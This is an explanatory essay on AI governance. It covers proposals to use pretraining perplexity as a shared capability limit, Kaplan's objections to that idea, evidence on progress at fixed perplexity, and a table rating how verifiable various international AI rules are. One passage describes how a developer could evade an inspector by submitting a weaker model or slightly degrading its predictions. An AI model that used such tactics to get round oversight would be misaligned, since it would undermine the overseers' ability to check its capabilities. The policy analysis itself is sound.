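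In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a measure that might offer a middle option between counting chips and testing behaviour. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed comparing developers' models by perplexity and using that measure to inform shared safety standards.

Developers begin by training a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct next words probabilities *p₁* to *pₙ*, then:

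*perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)*

If a model gives two correct words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

Pachocki argues that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from this training in prediction, and that other techniques mainly put it to use. Perplexity also reflects better algorithms and data, which a count of operations misses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure, but thought it much better than compute alone because efficiency seemed to have contributed a lot to recent acceleration.

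Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made a broader proposal. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how smart their systems become, with safeguards in place before each increase. Faisal (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people's own abilities grew.

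Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code by trial and reward. Companies could easily game the limit, and it would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

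Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some evidence on the size of the first problem. It compared models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity after pretraining, scores on a combined index of abilities still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, and companies facing a cap would have more reason to improve models in other ways.

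Halving the speed would still help. An inspector could also measure perplexity with fairly little computation, by running the model on secret text inside a computing cluster that both sides trust, without repeating any training. But the developer could hand over a weaker model than the one it uses, or degrade the model's predictions slightly to stay within the limit. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each company would adopt the limits itself and promise not to cross them until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Without an outside inspector, that promise would be another assurance, though one based on a better number.

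### Which rules can other countries check?

The table rates the main kinds of rule by how well a rival government could check compliance, assuming it had the access each check would need.

| Rule | How well can others check it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute money or chips to a joint project | Well | The partners can see what the project receives and does |
| Send every new AI chip to a monitored site | Well | A few factories make almost all of them |
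| Declare every data centre above 10,000 H100-equivalents | Well, unless the state conceals one | Satellites can see the cooling equipment |
| Keep training at declared sites below a limit | Partly | Inspectors need close access until better technology is ready |
| Keep no undeclared clusters of around 1,000 chips | Partly | Records and informants may reveal what satellites miss |
| Keep a declared model's abilities or perplexity below a limit | Partly | Tests can reveal a breach but can't rule one out |
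| Do no forbidden research at declared laboratories | Partly | Auditors can review code and interview staff |
| Do no forbidden research in secret | Hardly at all | A small team may need only a few chips |
| Keep humans involved in military decisions | Hardly at all | It depends on software inside weapons and command systems |

Harack and colleagues reach similar conclusions about several of these. They think countries could already verify a joint project, but not rules on data-centre computing. They are less sure about a shared system for detecting AI emergencies, which might become verifiable after five years of serious effort. They think rules on AI-enabled weapons are very hard to verify now, and that prospects would be limited even after those five years.

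How a government words a rule affects its place in this ranking. "No undeclared clusters" is easier to check than "no forbidden training" because an inspector only has to find the chips. The reported Shenzhen understanding on military AI has no version that is as easy to check. A drone that waits for an officer's approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and its owner could change that with a software update after the inspectors left.
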